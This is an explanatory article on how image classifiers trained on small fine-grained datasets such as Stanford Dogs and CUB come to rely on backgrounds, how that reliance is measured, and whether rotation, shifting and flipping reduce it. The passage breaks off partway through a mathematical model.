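# Background reliance of image classifiers trained on small fine-grained datasets, and the effect of augmentation

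## What background reliance is and how it is measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and outputs a label from a fixed list. It learns from photographs that people have labelled, but ordinary training doesn't show it which pixels the label refers to. A photograph labelled "beagle" may also show grass, furniture, people or sky around the dog. Background reliance is the degree to which a classifier's output changes when only those surroundings change.

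Suppose a breed classifier outputs "beagle" for a dog on a lawn, but "basset hound" for the same dog photographed on a sofa in the same pose and light. Only the scene changed, so it must account for the different output. *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (2023) describes how a model may learn to predict "dog" from grass if most pictures of dogs in its training set show grass, and then do poorly on dogs in other places. But grass helps to tell beagles from basset hounds only if one breed appears on it more often than the other in the training pictures.

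### Terms

The foreground consists of the pixels of the object that the label names, and the background is every other pixel. In a photo labeled as a dog, for example, the background includes a person holding the leash and a number printed in the corner.

A fine-grained dataset is a labelled image set whose classes are subtypes of one kind of thing, such as dog breeds, bird species or car models. The classes differ little from one another (low between-class variation), but images within a class can differ a lot (high within-class variation). *Novel Dataset for Fine-Grained Image Categorization* gives the example of the Japanese spaniel and the papillon, which have very similar colouring and differ mainly in the face. Two dogs of the same breed, however, may differ in age, pose and even coat colour.

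A spurious correlation is an association between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but may not hold where people use the model. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) formalise this in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* by giving each image a class and a spurious attribute, here the type of scene. Each combination of the two is a group, such as beagles on lawns or beagles on sofas. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any group.

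A shortcut is a decision rule based on a spurious correlation. It scores well on test images from the same distribution as the training images and fails on others. The correlated feature can be a natural background (the scene photographed behind the object) or a synthetic mark (a shape, digit or pixel that experimenters add to indicate the label). A synthetic mark usually has the same position and appearance each time, whereas a natural background such as the water behind a seabird has no fixed position or outline and is absent from some seabird images.

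Geometric augmentation means training on randomly rotated, shifted or flipped copies of the images. Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024), in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, give typical settings from their work on chest X-rays: for images 224 pixels wide, shifts of up to 28 pixels, rotations of up to 40 degrees either way, and a flip with 50% probability. Object and background move together, so rotating a photo of a beagle on a lawn tilts both the dog and the grass. Background replacement instead puts the cut-out object onto a new scene.

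### Why a random test split cannot reveal a shortcut

Developers usually shuffle a collection of photographs, train a classifier on one part and test it on the rest. If 90% of the beagles in the collection are on lawns, about 90% of the beagles in the test set are too. A classifier that uses the lawn to identify beagles therefore works about as often in the test as it did in training, and the test score doesn't show whether it uses the lawn or the dog. A larger test set drawn the same way doesn't help, because it has about the same mix of backgrounds. To tell which one the classifier uses, researchers have to find or make images in which the background no longer predicts the label.

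Bassi and colleagues describe a real case from medical imaging. Many early COVID-19 classifiers were trained on collections whose COVID-19 X-rays came from different hospitals than their other X-rays, so features specific to a hospital indicated the class. Some of these classifiers reached nearly 100% accuracy on test images from the same collections, but their performance dropped sharply on X-rays from hospitals not represented in the training data.

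### Three datasets

Stanford Dogs contains 20,580 photographs of 120 breeds, which Khosla and colleagues selected from ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs. Their text gives the total as more than 22,000, but their table and the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, both list the lower figure. They set a fixed split with 100 training images per breed and at least 50 for testing. Each image has a bounding box, a rectangle drawn around the dog. A large proportion of the images contain people and man-made surroundings, which makes the backgrounds more varied than in most animal datasets.

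CUB-200-2011 is a similar dataset of birds. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, collected 11,788 photographs of 200 species from Flickr, with 60 pictures for most species. Even expert bird watchers can barely tell some pairs of species apart, including many sparrows. *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2023) reports 5,994 training and 5,794 test images. This is about 30 training images per species, under a third of the number per breed in Stanford Dogs. Caltech warns on the dataset's page that the test images may overlap with ImageNet, so a network trained on ImageNet may already have been trained on some of them. This is a greater concern for Stanford Dogs, because all its pictures come from ImageNet.

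Waterbirds is an artificial dataset with only two labels. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) sorts the CUB species into waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) and landbirds (all the rest). Each bird was cut out along its outline and pasted onto a photograph from Places, a collection of scenes. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on water and land.

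A rule that used only the scene and ignored the bird would therefore be right on 95% of the training pictures and half of the test pictures. Real networks rely partly on the scene. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, in the ordinary way, it reached 97.3% average test accuracy and 60.0% in the worst group. They weighted the average by each group's share of the training set, so it approximates the score on a random split. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures (1.2%) show a waterbird on land, so a classifier could mislabel all such pictures and lose little more than one percentage point of this average.

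Aniraj and colleagues use Waterbirds differently. They train on the original CUB photographs with all 200 species labels, then test on the Waterbirds pictures, where the species are the same and only the background is new.

### Biased, standard and deceiving tests

The most controlled way to measure background reliance is to add a background feature that identifies the class. Bassi and colleagues wrote a white number from 0 to 119 in the top left corner of every Stanford Dogs training picture, one number per breed. They then tested on three versions of the test set. The biased version has the same numbers as the training pictures, the standard version has none, and the deceiving version has numbers that belong to other breeds. Each false number shares no digit with the true one, so reading only part of it doesn't help the classifier.

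A drop from the biased to the standard test measures how far the classifier depended on the number. A further drop on the deceiving test means that the wrong number makes the classifier misidentify dogs it could otherwise recognize. Bassi and colleagues also trained a reference classifier on unmarked pictures. Without it, they could not tell whether a poor score on the standard test meant that the shortcut had kept the classifier from learning the breeds or that 120 breeds were too hard for it.

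These tests detect only reliance on the planted mark. The lawns and sofas are identical in all three versions, so a classifier that depended heavily on lawns could still score the same on each. Equal scores can also come from a classifier that has learned almost nothing, so the size of the scores matters as well as the differences between them. One network in the experiment, trained with a penalty on background pixels that did not work properly on large pictures, had an area under the ROC curve of 0.55 on every version, where guessing gives 0.5.

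### Swapping backgrounds

For natural backgrounds there is no mark to leave out, so experimenters replace the scene. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, did this with ImageNet-9, a set of nine broad classes such as dog, bird and vehicle that they assembled from ImageNet. They cut out each object and pasted it onto a background from another picture. In the version they call Mixed-Same, the new background comes from a picture of the same class. In Mixed-Rand it comes from a random class, so it carries no information about the right label. The background gap is the difference in accuracy:

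gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

Suppose a breed classifier correctly labels 180 of 200 original test photographs (90%), 160 when the backgrounds are swapped with others from the same breed (80%), and 130 when they are swapped with backgrounds from random breeds (Mixed-Rand, 65%). The gap is 80 − 65 = 15 percentage points. Comparing Mixed-Rand with the original photographs would give 25 points and overstate the effect of the background's class information, because 10 of those points were lost to pasting and to breaking the original pairing of subject and background.

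That correction is substantial in practice. The ImageNet-trained networks that Xiao and colleagues tested scored between 11 and 21 points lower on Mixed-Same than on the original pictures, even though Mixed-Same keeps the class of the background the same. Cutting out objects leaves rough edges and sometimes traces of the old scene. Both swapped versions contain these faults, so subtracting one score from the other should remove most of their effect.

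The gap can still understate reliance, because it is a net figure. Suppose in the invented example that 40 dogs went from a right label to a wrong one when the background was swapped for another breed's, while 10 went the other way. The net loss is 30 dogs, the same 15 points, but the background determined whether the label was right for 50 of the 200 dogs. The gap also omits changes from one wrong breed to another. Backgrounds from random classes are only uninformative, so to test misleading ones, Xiao and colleagues built a third version, Mixed-Next, in which every object of one class gets a background from the next class on the list. It is the natural-scene counterpart of the deceiving test.

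Swapping backgrounds also depends on a good outline of each object. For their test set, Xiao and colleagues checked the cut-outs by hand and discarded those that left out the object or kept much of the original background.

### Background alone, foreground alone

A simpler test hides either the object or the background. Xiao and colleagues made background-only pictures by covering the object's bounding box with black or with a strip of the surrounding scene. They made foreground-only pictures by blacking out everything except the object. If a classifier does much better than chance with the object hidden, the background must carry information about the label, as it did on ImageNet-9.

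That finding describes what the scene contains, but it does not show whether the classifier would use the scene when the dog is visible. A network might be able to name a breed from the sofa alone, yet base its prediction mainly on the dog when it is in view. Hiding the object completely is also difficult, because a black rectangle still shows the object's size and rough shape, and size is itself a clue to the class. To estimate this leak, Xiao and colleagues took a network trained only on objects against black backgrounds and tested it on background-only pictures. It scored about 23%, where guessing would give 11%.

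Foreground-only accuracy has a different weakness because a bird surrounded by black is unlike anything in an ordinary training set. Aniraj and colleagues found that the accuracy of a ConvNeXt-B network trained on normal CUB photographs fell from 88.0% to 77.5% when they blacked out the test backgrounds. The same network, trained on blacked-out pictures, reached 85.7% on them, so the bird alone was enough to recover most of the lost accuracy. The ten-point fall therefore combines reliance on the background with unfamiliarity with blacked-out pictures, and this test doesn't show how much each contributes.

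### Heatmaps

Heatmaps colour each pixel according to its effect on the classifier's output. They show where in a picture the influence lies, which accuracy scores do not, and they need no altered photographs. Bassi and colleagues use a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the network's score for a chosen class and passes that score backwards layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If one input supplied 7 of the 10 points in a unit's value and another supplied 3, the first receives 70% of that unit's share. In the resulting heatmap, positive values mark pixels that raised the class score and negative values mark pixels that lowered it.

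Such a map explains the score of one class, normally the highest-scoring one, so it can miss background that changes the label by lowering another class's score. For example, if "beagle" scores 5 and a sofa in the background lowers the "basset hound" score from 6 to 4, the sofa changes the label from basset hound to beagle. The beagle heatmap can still be blank over the sofa, because the beagle score never depended on it. Bassi and colleagues point out this problem and note that a complete check would need a map for every class, which for 120 breeds takes a lot of computation if repeated at every training step.

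A network trained to produce clean heatmaps may still rely on the background. Bassi and colleagues report this for GAIN, a method that penalises background influence in a coarser kind of map called Grad-CAM. On chest X-rays, the GAIN network learned to produce maps that did not show its use of the background. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.466 on X-rays from outside hospitals, against 0.546 for an ordinary network with no heatmap training.

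## The view that small fine-grained datasets encourage background shortcuts

On this view, the background reliance that these tests detect comes largely from the training set. When two classes look alike, as some dog breeds do, and the object's appearance varies a lot between pictures, a few pictures of each class give little evidence about which features of the object separate them. The background is large and easy to detect, and in a small sample some of it matches the labels by chance, so it may separate the training pictures just as well as the object does.

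### A weak foreground signal

*Tsinghua Dogs Dataset*, by Zou, Zhang and colleagues, gives the example of Norwich and Australian terriers, which are so similar that a network has to find the few features that distinguish them. An aeroplane and a car, by contrast, differ in almost every part.

Networks tend to use whichever predictive feature is easier to learn. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Beyond Distribution Shift* with pairs of small images, one stacked above the other. The bottom image showed a coat or a dress, which the network was supposed to use. The top image matched the label in every training example. It showed either an aeroplane or a car in one version, which are harder to classify than coats and dresses, and a handwritten 0 or 1 in the other, which are easier. After training, the researchers blanked out the top image and tested each network on the bottom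 one alone. The network trained with aeroplanes and cars was 98.95% accurate, but the one trained with digits was only 50.75% accurate, which is no better than guessing. Both had scored above 99% on held-out pictures with the top image intact.

The clothes were equally hard to classify in both versions, so the difference came from the other image. In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) varied the difficulty of the real task instead. They generated artificial points with two binary properties and trained small networks to predict one of them. As they made the boundary for that property more complicated, networks of a fixed size relied more on the other property. If photographs behave the same way, networks trained on breeds that look alike should rely more on the background. But natural backgrounds rarely match the label every time, as the misleading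 feature did in the stacked images.

### Many appearances, few examples of each

Dogs of the same breed also vary a lot, and Khosla and colleagues note that some have clipped fur or wear clothes. A breed with four common poses, two age groups and three coat colours would have 24 combinations. A training set of 30 pictures would have little more than one picture per combination on average, and a set of 100 would have about four.

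If two breeds differ mainly in the face, a picture taken from behind contains almost none of the information needed to tell them apart. The network is still trained to fit the picture's label, and a patterned carpet in the background may be the easiest feature to use.

The count of 24 overstates the problem, because a network doesn't learn each combination separately. An ear has much the same shape on a brown dog as on a black one. Khosla and colleagues also removed largely occluded dogs and extreme close-ups by hand, so Stanford Dogs has fewer unusable pictures than an unfiltered collection would.

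### A large and easily detected background

In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) measured the bounding boxes around objects in ImageNet's validation pictures and found that they cover about half of the picture on average. The objects themselves must fill less, since a rectangle around a dog also contains some background between its legs and at the corners. Background such as grass or water also looks similar across a wide area, so a network can detect it from almost any patch, while the markings on a dog's face occupy a small area whose position varies from picture to picture.

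To test how much object size matters, Fatima and colleagues cut out the box around each object, filled the hole with generated scenery, and pasted the object back at a chosen size on either its own background or one from another class. They then tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. When the object filled a quarter of the picture, accuracy was 65.9% on its own background and 46.6% on the other. When it filled a sixteenth, accuracy was 38.6% and 8.7%, respectively. Changing the background therefore reduced accuracy by 29% in relative terms for the larger objects and 77% for the smaller ones.

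Shrinking an object also removes detail, but it does so equally on both backgrounds, so the comparison at each size is fair. The result doesn't depend on a small or fine-grained training set, because this network had learned 1,000 classes from a large dataset. In unaltered ImageNet, classes with smaller, less central objects were somewhat easier to identify after the object had been erased, but the correlation was weak.

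### Associations that arise by chance

The last step concerns sample size. Take a background feature, such as a fence, that appears in 30% of all dog pictures regardless of breed. Its frequency in a random sample of n pictures has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7/n = 0.21/n. For the difference between two breeds with n pictures each, the variances add up:

standard deviation of the difference = √(0.42/n)

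Suppose there are 200 such features. In a normal distribution, about 0.5% of values lie more than 2.8 standard deviations from the mean, so on average about one of the 200 features will differ by at least that much. The table shows how large that difference is and how well a rule based on this feature alone would classify the training pictures.

| Pictures per breed | Standard deviation | Difference at 2.8 standard deviations | Accuracy of the rule in training |
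|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.118 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 100 | 0.065 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.06 | 53% |

With 30 pictures per breed, for example, the fence might appear behind 14 beagles and 4 basset hounds. The rule "beagle if there is a fence, otherwise basset hound" is right for 14 beagles and 26 basset hounds, or 40 of the 60 training pictures. On new pictures it is right half the time.

The number of features that pass the threshold stays at about one whatever n is. The size of the difference shrinks as n grows, but slowly, since halving it takes four times as many pictures. A dataset with many classes also has many such differences. The 120 breeds in Stanford Dogs form 7,140 pairs, which gives about 7,300 differences of this size in total.

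A network can also combine features. With 60 pictures and 200 features, some weighted sum of the features will almost always fit every training label, even if the labels are random. A weighted sum of the same 200 features can almost never fit random labels for 2,000 pictures.

These figures use a normal approximation, which is rough at n = 30 because a feature can only appear in a whole number of pictures. They are also calculated as if the pictures were independent. Five photographs of one dog in one garden are not, and they count as little more than one picture of the background, which makes chance differences larger. On average, one feature in 200 passes the threshold whether or not the features are independent of each other. If they are independent, the probability that at least one passes is about 64%. The figures of 30% and 200 are invented, and real backgrounds have features of every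 frequency.

### Associations that do not shrink

A real association between background and class does not weaken as the dataset grows. Suppose the sea appears in 70% of seabird pictures and 10% of landbird pictures. The expected difference is 0.6 with either 30 or 1,000 pictures per class, but the standard deviation of the observed difference falls from 0.10 to less than 0.02. More pictures from the same source therefore make the association more reliable.

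The distinction also determines whether a developer will notice the problem. A fence that matched beagles by chance in training won't match them in the test set, so a network that relies on it will score worse there. That is ordinary overfitting, which Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, also distinguish from shortcut learning. Strictly speaking, the chance calculation explains how a small dataset can cause background reliance but not shortcuts, which require the sea or the lawn to be associated with the class in the whole collection.

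It's unclear how many associations between background and class fine-grained datasets contain. Bird species differ in habitat, but most dog breeds live in the same kinds of homes. Fatima and colleagues erased the objects from ImageNet pictures and had a ConvNeXt-Base network classify what was left. It did well on classes such as gondola, volleyball and snorkel. They also picked ten classes for which the network depended heavily on the object, and nine of those were dog breeds, including the Chihuahua, the papillon and the basset. Stanford Dogs is also drawn from ImageNet, so its backgrounds are probably of little use for identifying the breed, though ten hand-picked classes may not be representative.

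### Why training uses the background when the object is enough

So far the argument has relied on a weak foreground. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) ask why a classifier would use the background even when the object identifies the class perfectly and is easy to learn. Their running example is cows, mostly on grass, and camels, mostly on sand. They study linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum of the features, and find two causes, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

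**Geometric skew.** Many sets of weights can classify a training set perfectly. A max-margin classifier uses the smallest weights that still give every training picture a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Suppose each picture has a foreground value, positive for cows and negative for camels, and a background value of +1 for grass or −1 for sand. Let the hardest cow have a foreground value of 0.5 on grass and 2 on sand, and the hardest camel a value of −0.5 on sand and −2 on grass.

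A classifier that uses only the foreground needs a weight of 2, since 2 × 0.5 = 1. But a foreground weight of 0.8 and a background weight of 0.6 also work:

- cow on grass: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1
- cow on sand: 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1) = 1

The combined size of these weights is √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1, half that of the foreground-only solution, so the max-margin classifier uses them. If the cow with a foreground value of 0.5 is then shown on sand, its score is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the classifier labels it a camel, even though the sign of the foreground value alone would classify every animal correctly.

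The example works because the hardest picture is in the larger group. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that this is typical. On handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they found that the weights needed to fit the data grow with the number of training pictures. They suspect that larger samples include rarer and harder pictures, but they don't prove it. The few cows on sand are then easier to fit than all the cows together. If r is the size of the foreground weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all pictures, they show that

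1 − 2√r ≤ background weight ≤ 1/r − 1

When the exceptions are very easy to fit by comparison, say r = 0.01, the background weight is at least 0.8. As r approaches 1, the upper limit on this weight falls to zero and the classifier stops using the background.

**Statistical skew.** Now suppose every cow has a foreground value of 1 and every camel −1, so that the exceptions are no easier than the rest. The max-margin classifier then gives the background no weight. But networks learn by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps, and training stops before it reaches that solution. At the start, every picture influences each step equally, so if 95% of the animals are on their usual ground, the foreground weight increases in proportion to 1 and the background weight in proportion to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9.

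Later steps correct this, but they get smaller as the errors shrink. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the background's share of the score, relative to the foreground's, falls only as fast as 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Halving that share requires squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 units to 1,000,000. At any given time, the share is larger when the association is stronger.

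They tested this on neural networks with a dataset that contained each picture twice, once with a misleading feature that matched its class and once with one that didn't. They then duplicated the matching pictures until there were ten for every non-matching one. Duplicates add no new points for the classifier to fit, so the geometry stayed the same. Networks trained on the unbalanced set still relied more on the added feature, both for digits and for CIFAR-10 photographs with a coloured line.

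Both skews depend on the proportion of exceptions, so they can also occur in large datasets. But a small dataset is more likely to contain no exceptions at all. If 5% of a breed's pictures lack the usual lawn, a random sample of 30 pictures has a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of including none of them, compared with 0.6% for a sample of 100. Without exceptions, training on that breed's pictures does not penalize a classifier for relying on the lawn.

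If the task is easy, even a few exceptions may be enough to keep a network from relying on a misleading property. When Sreekumar and Boddeti trained small networks on well-separated clusters of points, ordinary training barely used the misleading property until about 99% of the data carried the association, which they call surprising given the max-margin results. The networks needed more exceptions when the boundary was complicated or the clusters overlapped. Telling terriers apart is closer to these harder tasks, so the skews are more likely to matter there than in the easy cases the theory covers.

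### Few-shot experiments

Few-shot learning is an extreme case of a small dataset. A network learns from many pictures of one set of classes, then has to recognise new classes from one or five examples each. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Rectifying the Shortcut Learning of Background for Few-Shot Learning*, used this set-up to measure the effect of backgrounds.

They took 27 training classes with 100 pictures each and 20 test classes with 40 pictures each from miniImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet, and cropped every picture by hand to a rectangle around the object. In each test, the network was given one or five examples of each of five new classes, averaged their features into one prototype per class and assigned each new picture to the most similar prototype. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The table gives accuracy in percent for two ways of training the network: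 a cosine classifier, which is trained on all the training classes at once, and a prototypical network, which is trained on small tasks like those in the test.

| Method | Training pictures | 1 example, original | 1 example, cropped | 5 examples, original | 5 examples, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine classifier | Original | 45.3 | 49.0 | 62.7 | 66.8 |
| Cosine classifier | Cropped | 44.8 | 52.2 | 60.9 | 68.7 |
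| Prototypical network | Original | 40.6 | 44.2 | 52.7 | 56.8 |
| Prototypical network | Cropped | 40.3 | 46.9 | 53.3 | 61.2 |

Networks trained on the original pictures scored about four points higher when the test pictures had no background. Networks trained on crops scored another two to four points higher on cropped test pictures. Luo and colleagues conclude that the background gives the network a shortcut during training that doesn't carry over to new classes. But cropping also makes the object larger, so some of the gain may come from extra detail.

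The comparison between one and five examples per class gives less support to the small-sample argument. With one example per class, a feature that appears in 30% of pictures has a probability of 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 of separating two classes perfectly by chance, so about 84 of 200 such features would do so. With five examples, the expected number is 0.16. If chance matches were the main problem, cropping the test pictures should help far more with one example than with five. For networks trained on the original pictures, the gain was 3.7 points with one example and 4.0 with five, for both methods. On the full miniImageNet, the cosine classifier gained more with one example (4.0 points against 2.6), but the difference is still small. One reason may be that these methods average all features instead of selecting the ones that happen to match.

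Luo and colleagues compared cosine classifiers trained on cropped and original pictures, and their results for three dog breeds show no sign that backgrounds in training did harm. On original test pictures, training on crops lowered accuracy by 12.0 points for malamutes, 10.3 for golden retrievers and 9.7 for dalmatians. Luo and colleagues attribute losses like these to small objects in complex scenes, which a network trained on crops has never encountered. But the same breeds also lost between 3 and 6 points on cropped test pictures, where that explanation doesn't apply. The average gain on cropped test pictures came from classes such as theatre curtains and mixing bowls.

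Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers*, deliberately build the chance match into their test. A captioning model lists the nouns and adjectives that apply to each picture. Their program then picks one attribute for each class, for example "blue" for vases and "green" for bowls. The example vases are all blue and not green, while the test vases are green and not blue, so a classifier that relies on colour will call the test vases bowls. The main score is the accuracy on the worst class in each task, averaged over many tasks. The test covers attributes of the object as well as the background, so it measures reliance on misleading features in general. The match is also complete, which is rare in natural samples of more than a few pictures.

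*SpurAudio* (2026) extends the question to sound with a benchmark for few-shot audio classifiers. Cropping cannot remove the background from these recordings because background and foreground overlap in time and frequency.

### Do varied backgrounds protect the network?

Stanford Dogs has unusually varied backgrounds, which seems to count against the view that small fine-grained datasets encourage background shortcuts. If 100 pugs are photographed in 100 different rooms, no particular room helps a classifier identify the breed.

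Varied backgrounds weaken associations that many pictures share, but they also give each picture details that no other picture has. One pug may sit beside a red cushion and another under a striped lamp, and a large enough network can learn to label each picture by its detail. Each detail lowers the training error for one picture, and once the error is low, further training does little to teach the network what pugs look like.

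The training curves of Luo and colleagues are consistent with this view. The prototypical network's training error fell to zero within ten epochs (passes through the training data), while its error on new classes stayed high. When they switched at random between the cropped and original versions of each picture, the network learned more slowly and made fewer errors on new classes. But the training error fell just as fast on crops alone, so the network could memorise pictures that had hardly any background.

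Memorising details like the red cushion also does a different kind of damage, because the network learns less about the dogs and so becomes less accurate on any background. The cushion won't appear behind a new dog, so it rarely pushes the network towards a particular wrong breed. A test that swaps backgrounds could therefore show almost no gap in accuracy, even though the backgrounds had interfered with the network's training.

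Showing the same scene behind different classes prevents a classifier from associating that scene with one class. Luo and colleagues give the example of camera traps, fixed cameras that photograph whatever animal walks past. All the pictures from one camera show the same scene, so the scene can't help to tell the species in them apart. But if a dataset contains a hundred different living rooms and each appears with only one breed, the room could still help to identify the breed.

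## The view that rotation, translation and flipping weaken background signals

Developers can't always collect photographs with more varied backgrounds, but they can easily rotate, shift and flip the ones they have. On this view, the altered copies weaken background signals in two ways. Rotations and shifts move anything that has a fixed place in the frame, sometimes out of the picture. The copies also change how often each feature of the object appears in training, which can change what a network learns first.

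### Moving a mark out of the frame

Take a square mark 22 pixels wide in the top left corner of a picture 224 pixels wide. Its centre lies 11 pixels from the top edge and 11 from the left. Now apply the settings that Bassi and colleagues used for chest X-rays, starting with a random shift of up to 28 pixels in each direction. The centre crosses the left edge if the picture moves more than 11 pixels to the left, which happens in 17/56 or about 30% of draws. The same holds for the top edge, so

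probability that the centre leaves = 1 − (1 − 17/56)² ≈ 0.51

The mark disappears completely in only about 20% of draws and stays whole in 25%. In the rest, the edge of the image cuts off part of it.

Rotations remove the mark more often. Its centre is 101 pixels to the left of the picture's middle and 101 above it, which puts it about 143 pixels away along the diagonal. The edges are only 112 pixels from the middle at their nearest points. After a rotation by θ degrees, the centre of the mark is outside the frame if

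143 × cos(45° − θ) > 112

The centre of the mark leaves the image when the rotation is between about 6.6 and 40 degrees in either direction. If the angle is drawn uniformly from −40 to 40 degrees, this happens in (40 − 6.6)/40, or about 83%, of draws. The whole mark disappears in about 58%. A flip only moves the mark to another corner.

Rotating a picture and then shifting it moves the centre of the mark out of the frame in about 78% of draws, slightly fewer than rotation alone, because some shifts bring the mark back. The remaining 22% matter because training uses a new random copy of each picture in every epoch. Over 100 epochs, a network would train on each picture about 22 times with the centre of the mark in view, and each time the mark would still identify the class.

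These figures also depend on the mark being in a corner. A mark at the middle of the top edge would have its centre 101 pixels from the middle of the picture, and no rotation could push it out. Rotations never remove anything within 112 pixels of the middle, a circle that covers 79% of the picture. Shifts of up to 28 pixels never remove anything from the central square 168 pixels wide, which covers 56%. A dog in the middle of the picture therefore stays in view, but so does most of a lawn that fills the lower half.

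Bassi and colleagues note that rotating or shifting an image can partly or completely remove a synthetic mark, and they used no augmentation in their Stanford Dogs experiments to keep the mark as strong as possible.

### Finding a mark that has only moved

A convolutional network applies small grids of weights, called filters, at every position in the picture. Each filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels under it. If a mark moves 20 pixels to the right, so does the filter's response to it. Many networks then take the average or maximum response over all positions. This step, called global pooling, keeps the strength of the response but discards its location.

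A filter that detects the number 17 in one corner will therefore also detect it elsewhere. If every training image containing a 17 is labelled "beagle", shifting the images does little to stop the network from relying on the number, as long as it stays visible. Rotations and flips change the number's appearance, but the network trains on those versions too and can learn to associate a tilted or mirrored 17 with "beagle".

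Shifts should weaken a background signal more when the signal is the position of a mark. For example, Bassi and colleagues added a white pixel to the background of handwritten digit images, at a position that depended on the digit. The white pixels all look the same, so a shift can move the pixel for a 3 towards the position that indicates a 7. But a network could not have used this signal at all if pooling discarded all information about location.

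### How the borders of a picture reveal position

Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that convolutional networks use position and traced the effect to the image borders. They trained a network with a single 5 × 5 filter and global pooling, and it learned to tell perfectly whether the same patch was in the top left or bottom right corner.

For example, if a filter replaces each pixel in a row of five with its right-hand neighbour, the whole row moves one place to the left.

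- With a bright pixel at the right end, 0 0 0 0 1 becomes 0 0 0 1 0, and the maximum is 1.
- With a bright pixel at the left end, 1 0 0 0 0 becomes 0 0 0 0 0, and the maximum is 0.

In the second row, the bright pixel has moved past the edge, where the network keeps no output. The two rows contain the same pixels but have different maxima, so position affects the result despite the pooling.

One small filter loses only a pixel or two at the edge, but the effect reaches further with each layer of a deep network. To measure how far, Kayhan and van Gemert placed a small photograph in one of two opposite corners of a black square and added a black border of increasing width. A ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, could still distinguish the corners with a border of 128 pixels. No point in a 224-pixel picture is more than 112 pixels from an edge, so the effect can cover the whole picture.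 Filters trained on ImageNet carried position information further from the edge than random filters, which suggests that ordinary training strengthens the effect.

They then tested whether networks use position when they don't need it. The task was to decide whether a red block was left or right of a green one. In training, one class always appeared near the top of the picture and the other near the bottom. One test set kept this arrangement and the other reversed it, like the biased and deceiving tests described earlier. The table gives the accuracy of a four-layer network with different treatments of the border.

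| Treatment of the border | Same positions as in training | Positions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zeros around the picture, output the same size as the input | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Opposite edges joined | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Zeros around the picture, all outputs kept | 89.7% | 89.7% |

With no padding, or with the usual padding in the second row, the networks relied almost entirely on height. Full convolution, which keeps all outputs, made position useless, and the network then learned the order of the colours and was right about 90% of the time.

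Removing position information also helped more when there was less data. With 50 training pictures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, full convolution raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 26.4% to 31.1%. With all the training pictures, full convolution made little difference. This fits the argument that networks are more likely to use accidental features when trained on small datasets. However, the pictures contained no planted mark, and part of the gain may come from recognising objects wherever they appear. Kayhan and van Gemert also caution that position can be useful evidence, since photographs usually show the sky at the top and sofas at the bottom.

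Augmentation changes only the training pictures and removes less of the dependence on position than full convolution, which changes the network itself. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), Engstrom, Tran and colleagues tested networks on 775 combinations of rotations up to 30 degrees and shifts up to about 10% of the picture's width. They counted a picture as correct only if the network labelled every version correctly. Training on random rotations and shifts raised this score from 2.8% to 58.9% on CIFAR-10, but only from 31.4% to 32.9% on ImageNet.

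For shifts alone, the ImageNet score fell from 60.4% to 45.7%. Accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures also fell, from 76.0% to 66.0%. Accuracy under a randomly chosen rotation and shift rose from 63.4% to 68.6%, so augmentation helped in the typical case but did not make the output independent of position. Engstrom and colleagues got better results by generating ten random versions of each training picture and training on only the one with the largest error. This raised the ImageNet score over all 775 combinations to 52.8%, with 76.1% accuracy on unaltered pictures.

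### Changing what a network learns first

Augmentation may also help when it leaves a background signal in place. Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022), in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, argue that augmentation changes how quickly a network learns some features relative to others. If most cows in a training set face right, for example, a network may learn to recognise right-facing cows and memorise the few that face left. Adding flipped copies makes both views equally common, which encourages the network to learn both.

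The mathematical model has two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each image consists of P patches, and each patch is a list of d numbers.

- One patch contains a good feature multiplied by the label. There are K such features, v₁ to v_K, which could stand for different views of a dog. Feature v_k appears in a fraction ρ_k of the pictures. Each feature has length 1 and is at right angles to the others.
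- Another patch contains the dominant noise, a random list of numbers with length of about σ. It differs from picture to picture and carries no information about the class, like the red cushion beside a single pug.
- The remaining patches contain at most a weak feature that points to the wrong class. The simplified derivation below leaves them empty.

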